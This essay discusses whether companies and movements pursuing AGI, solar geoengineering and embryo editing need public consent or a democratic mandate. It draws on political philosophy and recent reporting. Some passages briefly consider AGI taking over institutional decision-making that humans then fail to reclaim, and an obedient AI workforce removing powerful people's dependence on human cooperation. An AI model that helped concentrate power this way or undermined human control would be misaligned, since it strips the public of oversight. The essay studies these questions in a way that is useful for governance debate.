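# Mandate and legitimacy for a small group pursuing a transformative technology without broad public approval

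## The question and the terms it uses

A mandate is authorisation to act, given by the people someone acts for or puts at risk. Governments claim one after winning an election, and political philosophers have mostly discussed the idea with governments in mind. The question of a mandate also arises when a small movement or company sets out to build a technology that would change life for everyone, and most people have not approved it. The group has not been elected, but its members may well believe, perhaps with good arguments, that the people they have not asked will be glad of the result.

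Does such a group need permission, given that inventors don't usually ask for it? If it does, how many supporters would be enough? What does it owe people who have heard its case and still disapprove? Arguments about these questions often go wrong early because people use "popular", "legal", "right" and "legitimate" interchangeably in everyday speech.

### Transformative technology

Most inventions raise these questions only faintly. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), the ones that raise them sharply bring practically irreversible change to the course of human life and progress. A change can become irreversible simply because people build their lives around the products a technology makes possible, until nobody can withdraw those products without doing great damage. The change can also vary in how broad it is (how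 many parts of life it touches) and how extreme it is (how large it is for its period). A technology can spread through the whole economy without shifting measures of human well-being much, whereas the industrial revolution arguably did shift them.

A transformative technology, as the term is used here, would change the basic conditions of life for most people, is hard to reverse, and is hard for any one person to avoid. The last feature also matters for questions about permission. People who object to a new product, such as a video game, can usually choose not to buy it, but they couldn't opt out of a technology that dimmed the sun.

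### Three cases

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says it will try to build such systems directly. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

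Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles released in the upper atmosphere. Global temperature could start to fall within months, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), but the cooling would be uneven, and climate models cannot predict precisely how rainfall would change in each region. The start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million in one funding round to develop the particles, as Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*.

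Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), at least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, now work on editing embryos, although US law forbids making babies this way and most scientists think it is premature.

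Some of the cases fit the definition better than others. AGI and solar geoengineering would affect people whatever they chose. Genome editing would spread family by family, and an adult today could ignore it for life. Edited children and their descendants could not opt out, and perhaps neither could everyone else's children, if editing became so common that being unedited was a handicap.

The groups involved are small. About 100 people met near Berkeley to discuss embryo editing and other topics. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* quotes one speaker, the physicist Stephen Hsu, predicting that historians would single out the meeting as part of the moment when humans took control of their own evolution. A summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026 drew a little over 250 people, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*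 (2026).

### What a mandate is not

Popularity is an attitude, while a mandate is something people confer. A government halfway through its term may be deeply unpopular and still hold its mandate, and a singer with a hundred million fans has none. Polls measure popularity. In one reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans called the pace of AI too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Even if the results had favored the AI companies, they would not have amounted to a mandate, because nobody had put a decision to the public and received an answer. A company could also read a poll as support while a critic reads it as a refusal. For example, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans who want development to slow down but very few who want it to stop completely, partly because most think the country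 must develop AI faster than China.

Legal permission comes closer to a mandate, since in a democracy the law traces back to voters. How close depends on what the lawmakers decided. Congress has long barred the US drug regulator from considering experiments with gene-edited embryos. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin Genomics, hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. If she succeeded, elected representatives would have decided the matter, which would give her something like a mandate, at least from Americans. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two draft resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. A company that met no prohibition there might be free to proceed because governments could not agree.

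*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) offers a useful rule for such cases in its discussion of the power that private firms gain through automated decisions. In their view, a company that hires and fires under employment law needs no new authorisation, because a legitimate government has already decided who holds that power. When a technology creates a new kind of power, or transfers an existing one to someone new, the earlier decision does not cover it.

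Being right is probably the most tempting substitute for a mandate. But even if the group's forecasts are correct and its critics are confused, inferring a right to rule from this is what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the premise the argument is missing, that whoever knows best what should be done may make the laws and enforce them. Under that premise, we could learn whether Catholics have a right to rule just by learning whether they are correct, and a powerful enough church would only need to convince itself that it was, and the same problem arises if economists take the place of Catholics.

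Estlund himself thinks expertise can support authority only when people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise. In a follow-up post, *On Bosses* (2006), he insists that his question is a real one and that some bosses can answer it.

An AI company might reply that it is nobody's boss, because it passes no laws and people are free to ignore it. This is a fair point against Estlund, whose argument is about coercive law and doesn't extend to an inventor on its own. Stone and Mittelstadt help extend it by defining power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests. A company that determines when superintelligence arrives has that kind of power even if it never gives an order. But so does a baker who opens a shop opposite another baker, so the definition needs a threshold before we can use it to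 decide who must ask permission.

### Legitimacy as a fact and as a right

Legitimacy is the right to decide a matter for others. Many social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, instead call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. Legitimacy in this sense is a fact about public opinion that a survey could measure.

Acceptance of this kind matters in practice. Marcus recounts that in 2024 a team began spraying sea-salt particles from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, and the project soon shut down after residents complained that nobody had consulted them. But acceptance is a poor guide to who has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Enron and Volkswagen were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They also describe an effect they call embeddedness, in which people become less willing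 to reconsider whether an institution should have its power as it becomes more a part of daily life. This should worry anyone who plans to build first and win acceptance later, because people will probably get used to a technology that is hard to reverse and hard to avoid, whether or not its makers had any right to introduce it.

The philosopher A. John Simmons takes the objection further in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). He argues that if legitimacy were only a matter of belief, a state could make itself more legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. He adds that many oppressed people have come to believe in the rights of those who held power over them.

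### Justification without legitimacy

Simmons mainly objects to a different confusion, between legitimacy and justification. Justifying a project means giving good reasons to think it worth doing, whoever does it. If a stranger expertly mends your leaking roof while you are away, the repair is justified because there were good reasons to mend the roof. But those reasons don't give the stranger a right to climb onto your roof, choose the tiles or send you a bill.

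Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm can be a good thing to have, and treat its willing customers admirably, without acquiring any right to have you as a customer. He calls the two qualities "independent variables". Even a state that benefited every subject would not gain a right to direct and coerce them, since we don't normally think that doing people unrequested favours gives us authority over them. Such a right could come from actual dealings between the parties, above all free and informed consent. He takes this view from John Locke, and it implies that legitimacy holds person by person, so a state may have authority over you because you agreed to it but not over a neighbour who didn't.

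This standard is very demanding when applied to technology. A thousand supporters of solar geoengineering can authorise it for themselves, but it would cool the planet for everyone. Locke allowed any number of people to form a society because doing so leaves everyone else as free as before. A transformative technology, almost by definition, changes the situation of people outside the group. Simmons accepts a similarly harsh result for states. He thinks a Lockean must reject their claims over people who never consented. Readers who find that absurd will want a weaker test than individual consent.

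Kant argued that people cannot securely enjoy their rights without a state, so everyone has a duty to enter one, and the reasons that justify the state also give it authority. Someone might make the same argument for AGI if humanity could not be safe without it. Simmons replies to Kant that even if I must join some state, it does not obviously follow that I must obey this one. His objection seems at least as strong when applied to a company. Even if the world needs AGI, that is not yet a reason why a particular company should decide how and when it arrives.

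A good enough reason can make it permissible for a group without legitimacy to use power it has no right to hold, though the people under that power still have a complaint. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but, as Stone and Mittelstadt observe, it was still better that it enforced the law against murder.

### The Singularitarians

The Singularitarians, an early group of AI enthusiasts, are an example of a movement that worked hard on justification and hardly addressed legitimacy. Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, asked to use it to build a movement, according to an Alignment Forum entry. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000) called Singularitarians its "partisans", people who didn't just believe it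 would happen but thought it desirable and worked to bring it about. Yudkowsky graded their activism, with 25% for helping when a chance came along, 50% for looking for chances and 80% for full-scale planning. The work soon went beyond advocacy, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out design features meant to make such an intelligence benevolent.

Being a Singularitarian was a personal decision, and Yudkowsky disclaimed any special authority to define the principles. Motives hardly mattered. People could be in it for godhood or for religious reasons, as long as they kept religion out of the engineering. Under the principle of Independence, a Singularitarian's desire to create the Singularity did not depend on help or permission from other Singularitarians. If all the others died, the last one would carry on.

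The principle of Globalism excluded anyone who meant to become the first superhuman and leave everyone else behind. A Singularitarian had to be willing to share whatever she expected to happen to most of humanity. This is a real moral constraint, and many ambitious projects would fail it. But it required her only to share the outcome, not to give other people a say in it.

Yudkowsky tells Singularitarians that they need no permission from one another, but he does not discuss whether they need any from the other six billion people then alive. He writes about those people with feeling, noting that 150,000 of them die every day, and he holds that the Singularity belongs to humanity. He also fears them a little, since public panic could lead to regulation. He comes closest to addressing consent when he suggests that a friendly superintelligence might respect every individual's choices, though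 this would give people a say only after someone had built it. His later proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, develops this idea. He declines to suppress other futuristic technologies because he can't presume to know better than the transhumanists developing them, but he does not show the same deference to people who would rather not have the technology at all.

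He does make a long case for justification. He argues that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He adds that delay would condemn people now living to die of old age, and that enforcing it would drive the work to rogue states and terrorists. Even if all of this were true, the roofer's problem would remain.

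It would be unfair to give too much weight to the silence, because a few people with no means of building a superintelligence had little to ask permission for. Yudkowsky also said plainly that the principles were not articles of faith, and he has since become one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence.

Others interested in radical technology did notice the gap. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, insisted that collective action and public policy were essential to making the outcome safe and fairly shared. He was writing for the audience of a think tank friendly to human enhancement, and only about half of those who answered its survey of that audience supported singularitarianism even to some extent. By 2023 the complaint was directed at companies with substantial resources, and Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* objected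 that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that AGI should exist.

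## Which activities need a mandate

A group pursuing a technology argues for it, researches it, builds it and eventually releases it, and might need permission for some of these activities but not for others. The complaint that a few chief executives decided AGI should exist makes these activities sound like a single decision.

### The stages of a project

A group does not need a mandate to argue for a technology. People in a free society may advocate things their neighbours dislike, and a group has to make its case before it can win approval. The Singularitarians were entitled to publish their principles even though hardly anyone had asked for a Singularity.

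The case for needing a mandate is much clearer for release. If a group ever needs permission, it needs it by the time it releases the technology, because release can affect people who have never heard of the group. For example, a company that dims the sun changes the climate for everyone living under it.

It is harder to say whether research and building need a mandate, partly because the technologies differ. A scientist can model solar geoengineering for decades without deploying it, and a laboratory can edit embryos without starting a pregnancy. In AI, research, building and deployment are difficult to separate, because finding out what a larger model can do usually means building it, and a company can then offer it worldwide over the internet. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, notes that companies now deploy basic research within weeks of discovery.

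A group that seeks public permission only when it is ready to release a technology may be asking too late. Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the investment ends up determining the company's agenda, whatever its legal structure. They point to the governance crisis at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days after staff and investors objected. If people can no longer refuse by the time they are asked, asking is a formality. The group therefore needs permission before it takes the money, and perhaps before it starts the research.

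But this conclusion would let majorities veto research because it offended them, even if it endangered nobody. They would also be voting when they knew least, since voters who wanted to know how dimming the sun would affect their region's rainfall would need someone to do the research first. And most research never leads to anything that would need a mandate.

This reply seems right about inquiry, but the worry about momentum is mainly about money. A government can stop twenty scientists with a promising idea much more easily than it can stop a company whose investors, employees and customers depend on it. A more sensible rule might be that a group needs permission by the last point at which a refusal could still stop it.

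Human cloning suggests that this point can come quite late. Lazar and Pascal cite it as proof that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology. Scientists had already cloned a sheep when governments began to ban the cloning of people, and the bans have largely held. But nobody had invested tens of billions of dollars in cloning people. By February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth $380 billion and OpenAI an estimated $500 billion, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. A government could still refuse these companies permission, but the time when it could do so easily has probably passed.

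### A democratic greenlight

Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, think the public debate has skipped the question of whether the public wants AGI at all. Politicians discuss guardrails, meaning rules that would make AI development safer, but Lazar and Pascal want a "democratic greenlight" first, an explicit decision by the public that it wants AGI. They argue, roughly, that AGI would change the basic conditions of everyone's life, that people should decide such changes together as equals, and that nobody has authorised a private company to decide this one. They conclude that companies should not pursue AGI until the public has said yes.

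AI companies can't easily dispute that AGI would change everyone's life, since they tell their investors that it will. Lazar and Pascal add a less familiar reason for requiring a mandate. If AGI is better than most people at every mental task, it will be better at governing too, and clubs, schools, workplaces and government agencies will be tempted to let it make and enforce their rules. Later they may let it choose their priorities. Lazar and Pascal don't expect people to take control back, because decades of research on automation show that people assigned to supervise a machine tend to fail at critical moments. If that is right, AGI could weaken the institutions people would need if they changed their minds about it.

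A large effect on everyone can't be enough by itself to make permission necessary, though. Lazar quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote a century ago that steam and electricity had done more to change how people live together than anything before them. People adopted steam power without a vote, so anyone who thinks AGI needs one has to either explain why steam didn't or accept that steam needed one too.

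Most of the disagreement is about whether people should decide such changes together. Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" to let companies pursue AGI unilaterally. They are right, but many undemocratic decisions are legitimate. People don't vote on their neighbours' religion or number of children, though over a few generations these choices change a society as much as most inventions do. Citizens of a democracy can also decide, as equals, to leave a matter to private choice.

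Lazar and Pascal's better argument is that a few people at very few companies are making the choice. Falling birth rates can transform a country, but they come from millions of couples each deciding about their own family. Steam power spread in a similar way, one mill and one railway at a time. A company that builds AGI, by contrast, may be deciding for everyone at once.

The claim that nobody has authorised these companies looks fairly secure. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against them, reports that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up the board.

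A company might answer that elected governments have authorised it by letting it carry on. By Stone and Mittelstadt's rule, this argument holds only if lawmakers have considered the new power and decided who should hold it. American lawmakers have considered parts of it. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation and dropped it at the last minute, as Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) recounts. But that debate was about who may regulate AI, and a legislator could have voted either way without a view on whether companies should build AGI.

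Lazar and Pascal do not specify what procedure would count as approval. It need not be a referendum. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that the communities AI would affect should have a meaningful say even in whether anyone pursues AGI, but they don't want the whole population to vote on every issue, because good decisions here need specialists. Elected representatives could decide, perhaps with advice from a citizens' assembly.

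Even after a yes, Lazar and Pascal would still want democratic oversight and a capable public developer working alongside the private ones. They expect profit and the public interest to conflict repeatedly on the way to AGI, for example over how companies gather and filter training data.

### Asking how and asking whether

AI companies consult the public about some things. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's "constitution", the written principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, dismisses this as little more than market research, since the company alone decides whether and how to use the answers. His main objection, which he repeated in November 2026, is that companies ask people how they would adjust the machine but never whether it should exist.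 Lazar and Pascal similarly distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, since whoever invites the input has already decided which matters are open.

Lovely was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just insisted that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely collects Amodei's statements about those processes. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but he would not arrange this now because legislatures are slow. In September he told CBS that some combination of elected governments might oversee the technology or govern it jointly, which would take years to set up. Yet he thinks what he calls powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the public will get its say after the companies have made the most important decision.

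It is a little unfair to blame companies for not asking the public, since they can commission polls but only governments can hold a binding vote. Critics can fairly demand that a company support a binding public decision and promise to abide by it, even if the answer is no. Lovely doubts that Amodei would accept a fully subordinate position to any government. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

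Lovely is also very sure that people would never vote to build AGI, and he asks Amodei whether any country's public would opt for a technology designed to replace its own labour. Perhaps none would if asked that way, but a question about curing cancer might get a different answer.

### Permissionless innovation

Townhall, a conservative American site, rejects the idea of voting on technology. Societies have rarely voted on inventions, and many people would say they have benefited as a result.

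The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends this arrangement, which he calls permissionless innovation. In his book of that title, he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society should deal with problems as they arise. The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed a similar "proactionary principle" in 2004 in response to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous. More puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He argues that they should judge risks by the available science rather than by public fears, and should count the benefits that a restriction would prevent.

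One reason for this view is that lawful trade is itself a freedom. If an inventor builds something and a customer wants it, their neighbours need a good reason to stop them, and finding the product strange or distasteful isn't one. The freedom to trade would be worth little if it covered only products a majority had already approved.

Another reason is that the people an invention would hurt can often see it coming, while many of those who would gain can't picture the gain yet, and some have not been born. Townhall thinks people would usually vote out of fear, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Delay would also mean more deaths if the technology could save lives. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei hopes that AI could compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years and help cure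 most cancers. If he is right, people who vote to wait are also deciding for cancer patients.

Townhall adds that the market is a check on innovators, because companies profit from making what people want and lose money on bad risks. Buying a product may not amount to consenting to it, but a company needs customers to have a large effect.

This is a strong case against putting ordinary inventions to a vote. It is weaker for transformative ones, because dealing with problems as they arise only works if someone is still able to deal with them. Thierer's own exception may apply to AGI, since some of the people building it warn that it could kill everyone, and Truthdig cites Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance. People who bear a risk without buying anything also have no say in a market. Solar geoengineering hardly fits the model of a willing buyer and seller, since nobody can cool the planet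 for just one customer.

Townhall also concedes that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches, which could undo its argument. Lazar and Pascal worry about AGI largely because it could change who holds power, and if they are right, Townhall's principle would give voters a say. Defenders of permissionless innovation might reply that almost every important technology shifts power, so this exception would leave little of the rule. They have a point, and anyone who wants a vote on AGI needs to say how large and how permanent a shift must be to require one.

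### Deployment as an act of aggression

Some opponents of AGI go further and call deploying it an act of aggression, even if it works exactly as its makers intend. They compare the makers to someone who drugs a short-sighted stranger and corrects his eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation goes perfectly, the stranger has a complaint because he was given no choice. An AGI that carried out its makers' values would also impose them on billions of people who hold different ones, and some of those people, or their governments, might use force to prevent it.

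Critics reply that this argument would have applied to industrialisation too, and that acting on it then would probably have done more harm than good. They also doubt that one maker's values would prevail. If Google sold an AGI that did only what Google wanted, a competitor could sell one that did what customers wanted, and they would buy that instead. These critics think it is safer to ensure that someone builds a good AGI than to try to stop everyone from building a bad one. Others say the majority is the one using force when it blocks a cure, because it acts against the people who need it, whereas people who dislike the technology can live without it, as the Amish live without cars.

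The comparison with the Amish doesn't suit a technology that is, by definition, hard to avoid. The reply about competition is better, but it depends on how AGI develops. Selling AGI looks like ordinary trade if several companies stay at roughly the same level, but it starts to look like conquest if one can pull far ahead of everyone else. A company that races because it expects the winner to gain a decisive lead can't reasonably tell the public that competition will protect them.

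AGI also differs from earlier instruments of power in a way that competition might not remove. A ruler with guns still needs soldiers, a company needs employees, and soldiers and employees can refuse. Powerful people have therefore always needed many others to cooperate, which works as an informal kind of permission. Someone who commanded a large enough workforce of obedient AI systems would not need that cooperation.

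Even so, "aggression" is probably too strong a word, because it suggests that the victims have a right to fight back. A group can owe people a say even if they have no right to attack its data centres.

### "Who elected you?"

On *60 Minutes*, the journalist Anderson Cooper remarked to Amodei that nobody had voted for the massive change that AI companies were bringing about. Amodei agreed, saying he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." CBS first broadcast the exchange on 16 November 2025, the date on the podcast edition, 60 Minutes' *The President's Pardon, Anthropic, Chess Boxing* (2025). Townhall places it in November 2026, when a clip of it was circulating online.

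Amodei proposes "responsible and thoughtful regulation". Reason suspects his motives, since Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller rivals out of the market. That may be a good argument against particular rules, but it doesn't answer Cooper, because Amodei can still be right that nobody elected him even if he has an interest in regulation. A more serious problem is that such regulation would give the public some say in how companies build AI but leave the companies to decide whether to build it.

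Townhall responds to the admission by arguing that no one elected Amodei or Altman and no one should have. Nobody elects surgeons or novelists, and we don't think less of them for it. Political theorists have worked through the same problem with charities and campaigners. In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" and complained that unelected activists had gained influence over companies and elected governments.

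*The Economist* assumed that no one had elected Oxfam and that this settled the matter. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, thinks it only introduces the problem. Martin Luther King Jr. represented African Americans far beyond his own congregation, though no electorate had authorised him. Montanaro calls such people "self-appointed representatives". On her account, someone represents a group by claiming to do so before an audience that accepts the claim. The musician Bono represented poor Africans to the G8 leaders because those leaders received him in that role.

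This makes Bono a representative, but not necessarily a legitimate one. Montanaro judges legitimacy by whether people have ways other than elections to authorise those who speak for them and hold them to account. She warns that self-appointed representatives may otherwise end up answering to their donors and investors. Her warning fits AI companies well. Lovely notes that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the G7 leaders in June 2026. If the three claimed to speak for humanity there, and the leaders accepted that claim, it would be fair to ask how humanity could remove them as its representatives.

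They could reply that they don't claim to represent anyone. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, points out that charities often say the same. Fewer than 10% of the international organisations in one survey claimed to speak for people in poorer countries. Accusing a group of representing people badly has little force if it isn't representing them at all. Rubenstein therefore proposes to judge such groups mainly by whether they misuse what she calls their "quasi-governmental" power.

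Rubenstein compares two campaigns. The advocacy groups ENOUGH and Global Witness helped write a section of a 2010 American law that required companies to show that their minerals had not financed conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Critics predicted that mining companies would move elsewhere and leave tens of thousands of miners without work, and Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, though ENOUGH disagrees. In the other campaign, Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations reported in 2011 that Ghana's health insurance scheme might cover as little as 18% of the population, while official figures implied 62%. The insurance authority attacked the report but later changed its counting method and arrived at a much lower figure.

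None of these groups was elected, so being unelected can't explain why Rubenstein thinks Oxfam's campaign fitted better with democracy, equality and justice. The conflict minerals case also qualifies the claim that arguing needs no mandate, because a group that drafts a law is doing more than arguing.

Applied to an AI company, Rubenstein's approach would replace Cooper's question with one about what power the company has and whether it is misusing it. But the comparison is limited, because a company that releases AGI may need nobody's agreement. ENOUGH and Global Witness, however influential, needed Congress to pass their section, and Ghana's government was free to ignore Oxfam. The lack of an election, which matters little while a group still has to persuade people, becomes very important once it can change their lives without doing so.

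## Consent that people actually give

An unelected group could still ask people for their consent. By the standard Simmons takes from Locke, that consent would be the best authorisation the group could have, and people who had agreed to a project could hardly complain afterwards that the group had forced it on them.

In medicine, the consent requirement lets a single patient with no expertise veto what the experts recommend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Plato argued that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as sick people go to a doctor, but modern medicine doesn't let even the doctor decide alone. If one patient can overrule a hospital about her own body, it seems that a company that would change the lives of eight billion people ought to ask for their consent too.

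The Oxford Principles, which a group of academics proposed for geoengineering, similarly recommend that researchers notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their informed consent in advance. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong asks whether this could be explicit consent, which a person states, or implied consent, which others infer from what the person does. Wong also considers hypothetical consent, but that is agreement people would give, not agreement they have given.

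### Explicit consent

Explicit consent counts only if it is informed and free. Wong lists ignorance, incompetence, coercion and manipulation among the things that make it invalid, so a patient who signs a form under sedation, or because the surgeon hid the risks, has not given valid consent. Asking everyone on Earth about solar geoengineering is practically impossible, but Wong thinks the answers might not be valid even if someone managed it.

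Part of the problem with consent is ignorance. A patient about to have her appendix out can learn how the operation went for thousands of earlier patients. Nobody has deliberately cooled a planet, so even the scientists couldn't tell a farmer exactly what she would be agreeing to. Ignorance doesn't by itself rule out consent, because people can knowingly accept a gamble. Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug don't know what it will do to them either, and we don't usually think their consent is worthless, but unlike the farmer, they can leave the trial if they start to feel ill.

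A more serious problem is that nobody could opt out of a geoengineered climate. If refusing changes nothing for the person who refuses, it is hard to see how their agreement could be voluntary in the way a patient's is. The same would be true of AGI.

People who are not yet born can't consent to anything, although they too would live in a cooled climate. Wong calls their explicit consent an impossible requirement. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that informed consent gives no reason to restrict heritable genome editing, and that the debate over the consent of future generations, which opponents of editing often appeal to, is confused. He seems to be right about consent, because nobody agrees to be born or chooses their genes, edited or not. A rule that required a child's consent beforehand would forbid having children at all. An edited child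 could still have a complaint, for example if the edit caused a disease, but it would be about harm rather than consent.

Wong doesn't conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. He thinks people who insist on explicit consent usually assume an ideal of democracy in which a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it has taken part in making it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may accept much less, since parliaments routinely pass laws without asking each citizen. Three researchers he discusses, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, moved toward the representative view. In 2009 they wanted informed consent for geoengineering research, but by 2013 they wanted legitimate political institutions that represent everyone the research affects and respect their moral rights.

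Consent through representative institutions is more realistic than asking every individual, but it may help a small group less than it seems to. A national parliament can speak for its citizens about a dam, but no parliament represents everyone in the world. A group that gives up on asking individuals still has to find an institution that can consent on their behalf.

### The veto dilemma

Suppose someone solved these problems and could ask every adult on Earth an honest question. What should happen if one of them said no?

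Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, thinks the idea of consent runs into trouble whether or not each person has a veto. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies Hansson's argument to AI in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. If everyone has a veto, requiring consent would effectively ban any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. If people don't have a veto, some of them will have to live with a project they refused. Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to call this informed consent, because the term means having the right to opt out.

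Requiring everyone's actual agreement before imposing a risk would rule out much more than grand projects. In *Risk* (2007), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson observes that anyone who drives a car slightly endangers everyone else in town. If driving required everyone's agreement, any resident could keep all the others off the road, which would produce what he calls "a society of stalemates".

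Even if people could veto only transformative technologies, it would take very little to stop a project. This limit would protect cars and most other inventions, and stopping a few dangerous projects might be exactly what the veto is for. But if only one in a million of the world's eight billion people refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes, some from people who had misunderstood the question or hoped to be paid to change their minds.

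A veto isn't neutral either, because someone who blocks solar geoengineering leaves everyone else in a warming climate they didn't consent to. If no one may change other people's conditions without their agreement, it is hard to explain why one person may keep those conditions in place against everyone else's wishes. The usual answer is that doing something to people is worse than failing to help them. That may be true, but it is a reason to be cautious about acting and doesn't give each person the power to forbid it.

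Hansson also objects that informed consent is a response to a finished proposal, which is a problem even where a veto would be practical. A patient accepts or refuses the operation on offer, but a town's residents, asked to approve a bridge, may have wanted a ferry. Similarly, a public that can only accept or reject AGI has no say in what else the same money and talent might have produced.

A company can still ask particular people for their consent. Stardust Solutions can ask its employees to accept the dangers of handling its particles, and a fertility clinic can ask a couple before it edits their embryo. Any employee or couple can refuse without stopping anyone else from going ahead.

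### "Our use is our consent"

Asking everyone for consent is very difficult, and some writers on risk have proposed a general method of inferring it from what people have already accepted. On this view, if people already live with a risky technology, we may infer that they consent to a new one that is about as dangerous. Others would infer consent from markets, where people reveal how much danger they will tolerate and at what price.

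Wong finds several weaknesses in this method. It needs an objective measure of when two technologies are equally risky, and nobody can reliably quantify the dangers of something as uncertain as geoengineering. It also assumes that people's values are the same in every part of life and don't change over time. But a man who rides a motorcycle for fun hasn't agreed to let a factory expose him to an equal danger. Even if these problems were solved, Wong notes, the method would invite the charge of technocracy, or rule by experts, because experts who knew the right measure could infer the public's consent without speaking to anyone.

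AI companies can claim a simpler form of consent, since people use their products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. In the Vox article where she complained about a handful of chief executives, the journalist Sigal Samuel considers the claim that "our use is our consent" and gives three reasons for rejecting it.

Her first argument is that users are poorly informed. Few know, for example, how much electricity the systems need. But by that standard, people don't consent to buying a car or a hamburger either, since few know how much energy goes into steel or beef. Ignorance matters more when it concerns the risk that the seller takes most seriously. Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, says that leaders of the top AI companies privately put the chance of human extinction at 20%. In a podcast that Daily Maverick quotes, he asks whether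 eight billion people even know this.

Samuel's second reason is pressure. She says she would not be on X if journalists didn't need it for their work, and many young people tell pollsters they wish nobody had invented social media, though they feel they have to use it. This pressure doesn't always invalidate consent, since most people take jobs because they need the money and their employment contracts still bind them. But it means that using a technology is a poor sign of approving of it. A translator who starts using AI because her competitors do may wish none of them had it.

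Her third reason, that using a chatbot isn't consenting to AGI, is the most convincing. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has agreed, at most, to a service and its terms. Samuel admires AI systems built for particular tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and thinks trying to build a machine that outdoes people at everything is a different project.

A customer can knowingly fund a company's project without authorising it. OpenAI's charter states its aims publicly, and a subscriber who has read it knows that her $20 a month helps pay for AGI. It is reasonable to say that she contributes to the project, and perhaps that she shares some responsibility for it. But a taxpayer who votes against a war also helps pay for it without having authorised it. Besides, an action can express consent only if not doing it would express refusal. If never having opened a chatbot counts as refusal,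 a great many people have refused. If it doesn't, it is unclear why using one should count as agreement.

### Risk without permission

Consent also matters for a reason that Wong distinguishes from legitimacy. Even if a project is legitimate overall, whoever runs it owes a justification to the particular people it puts at risk. A parliament may have every right to approve a chemical plant, for example, but the family next door can still ask why they should bear the danger.

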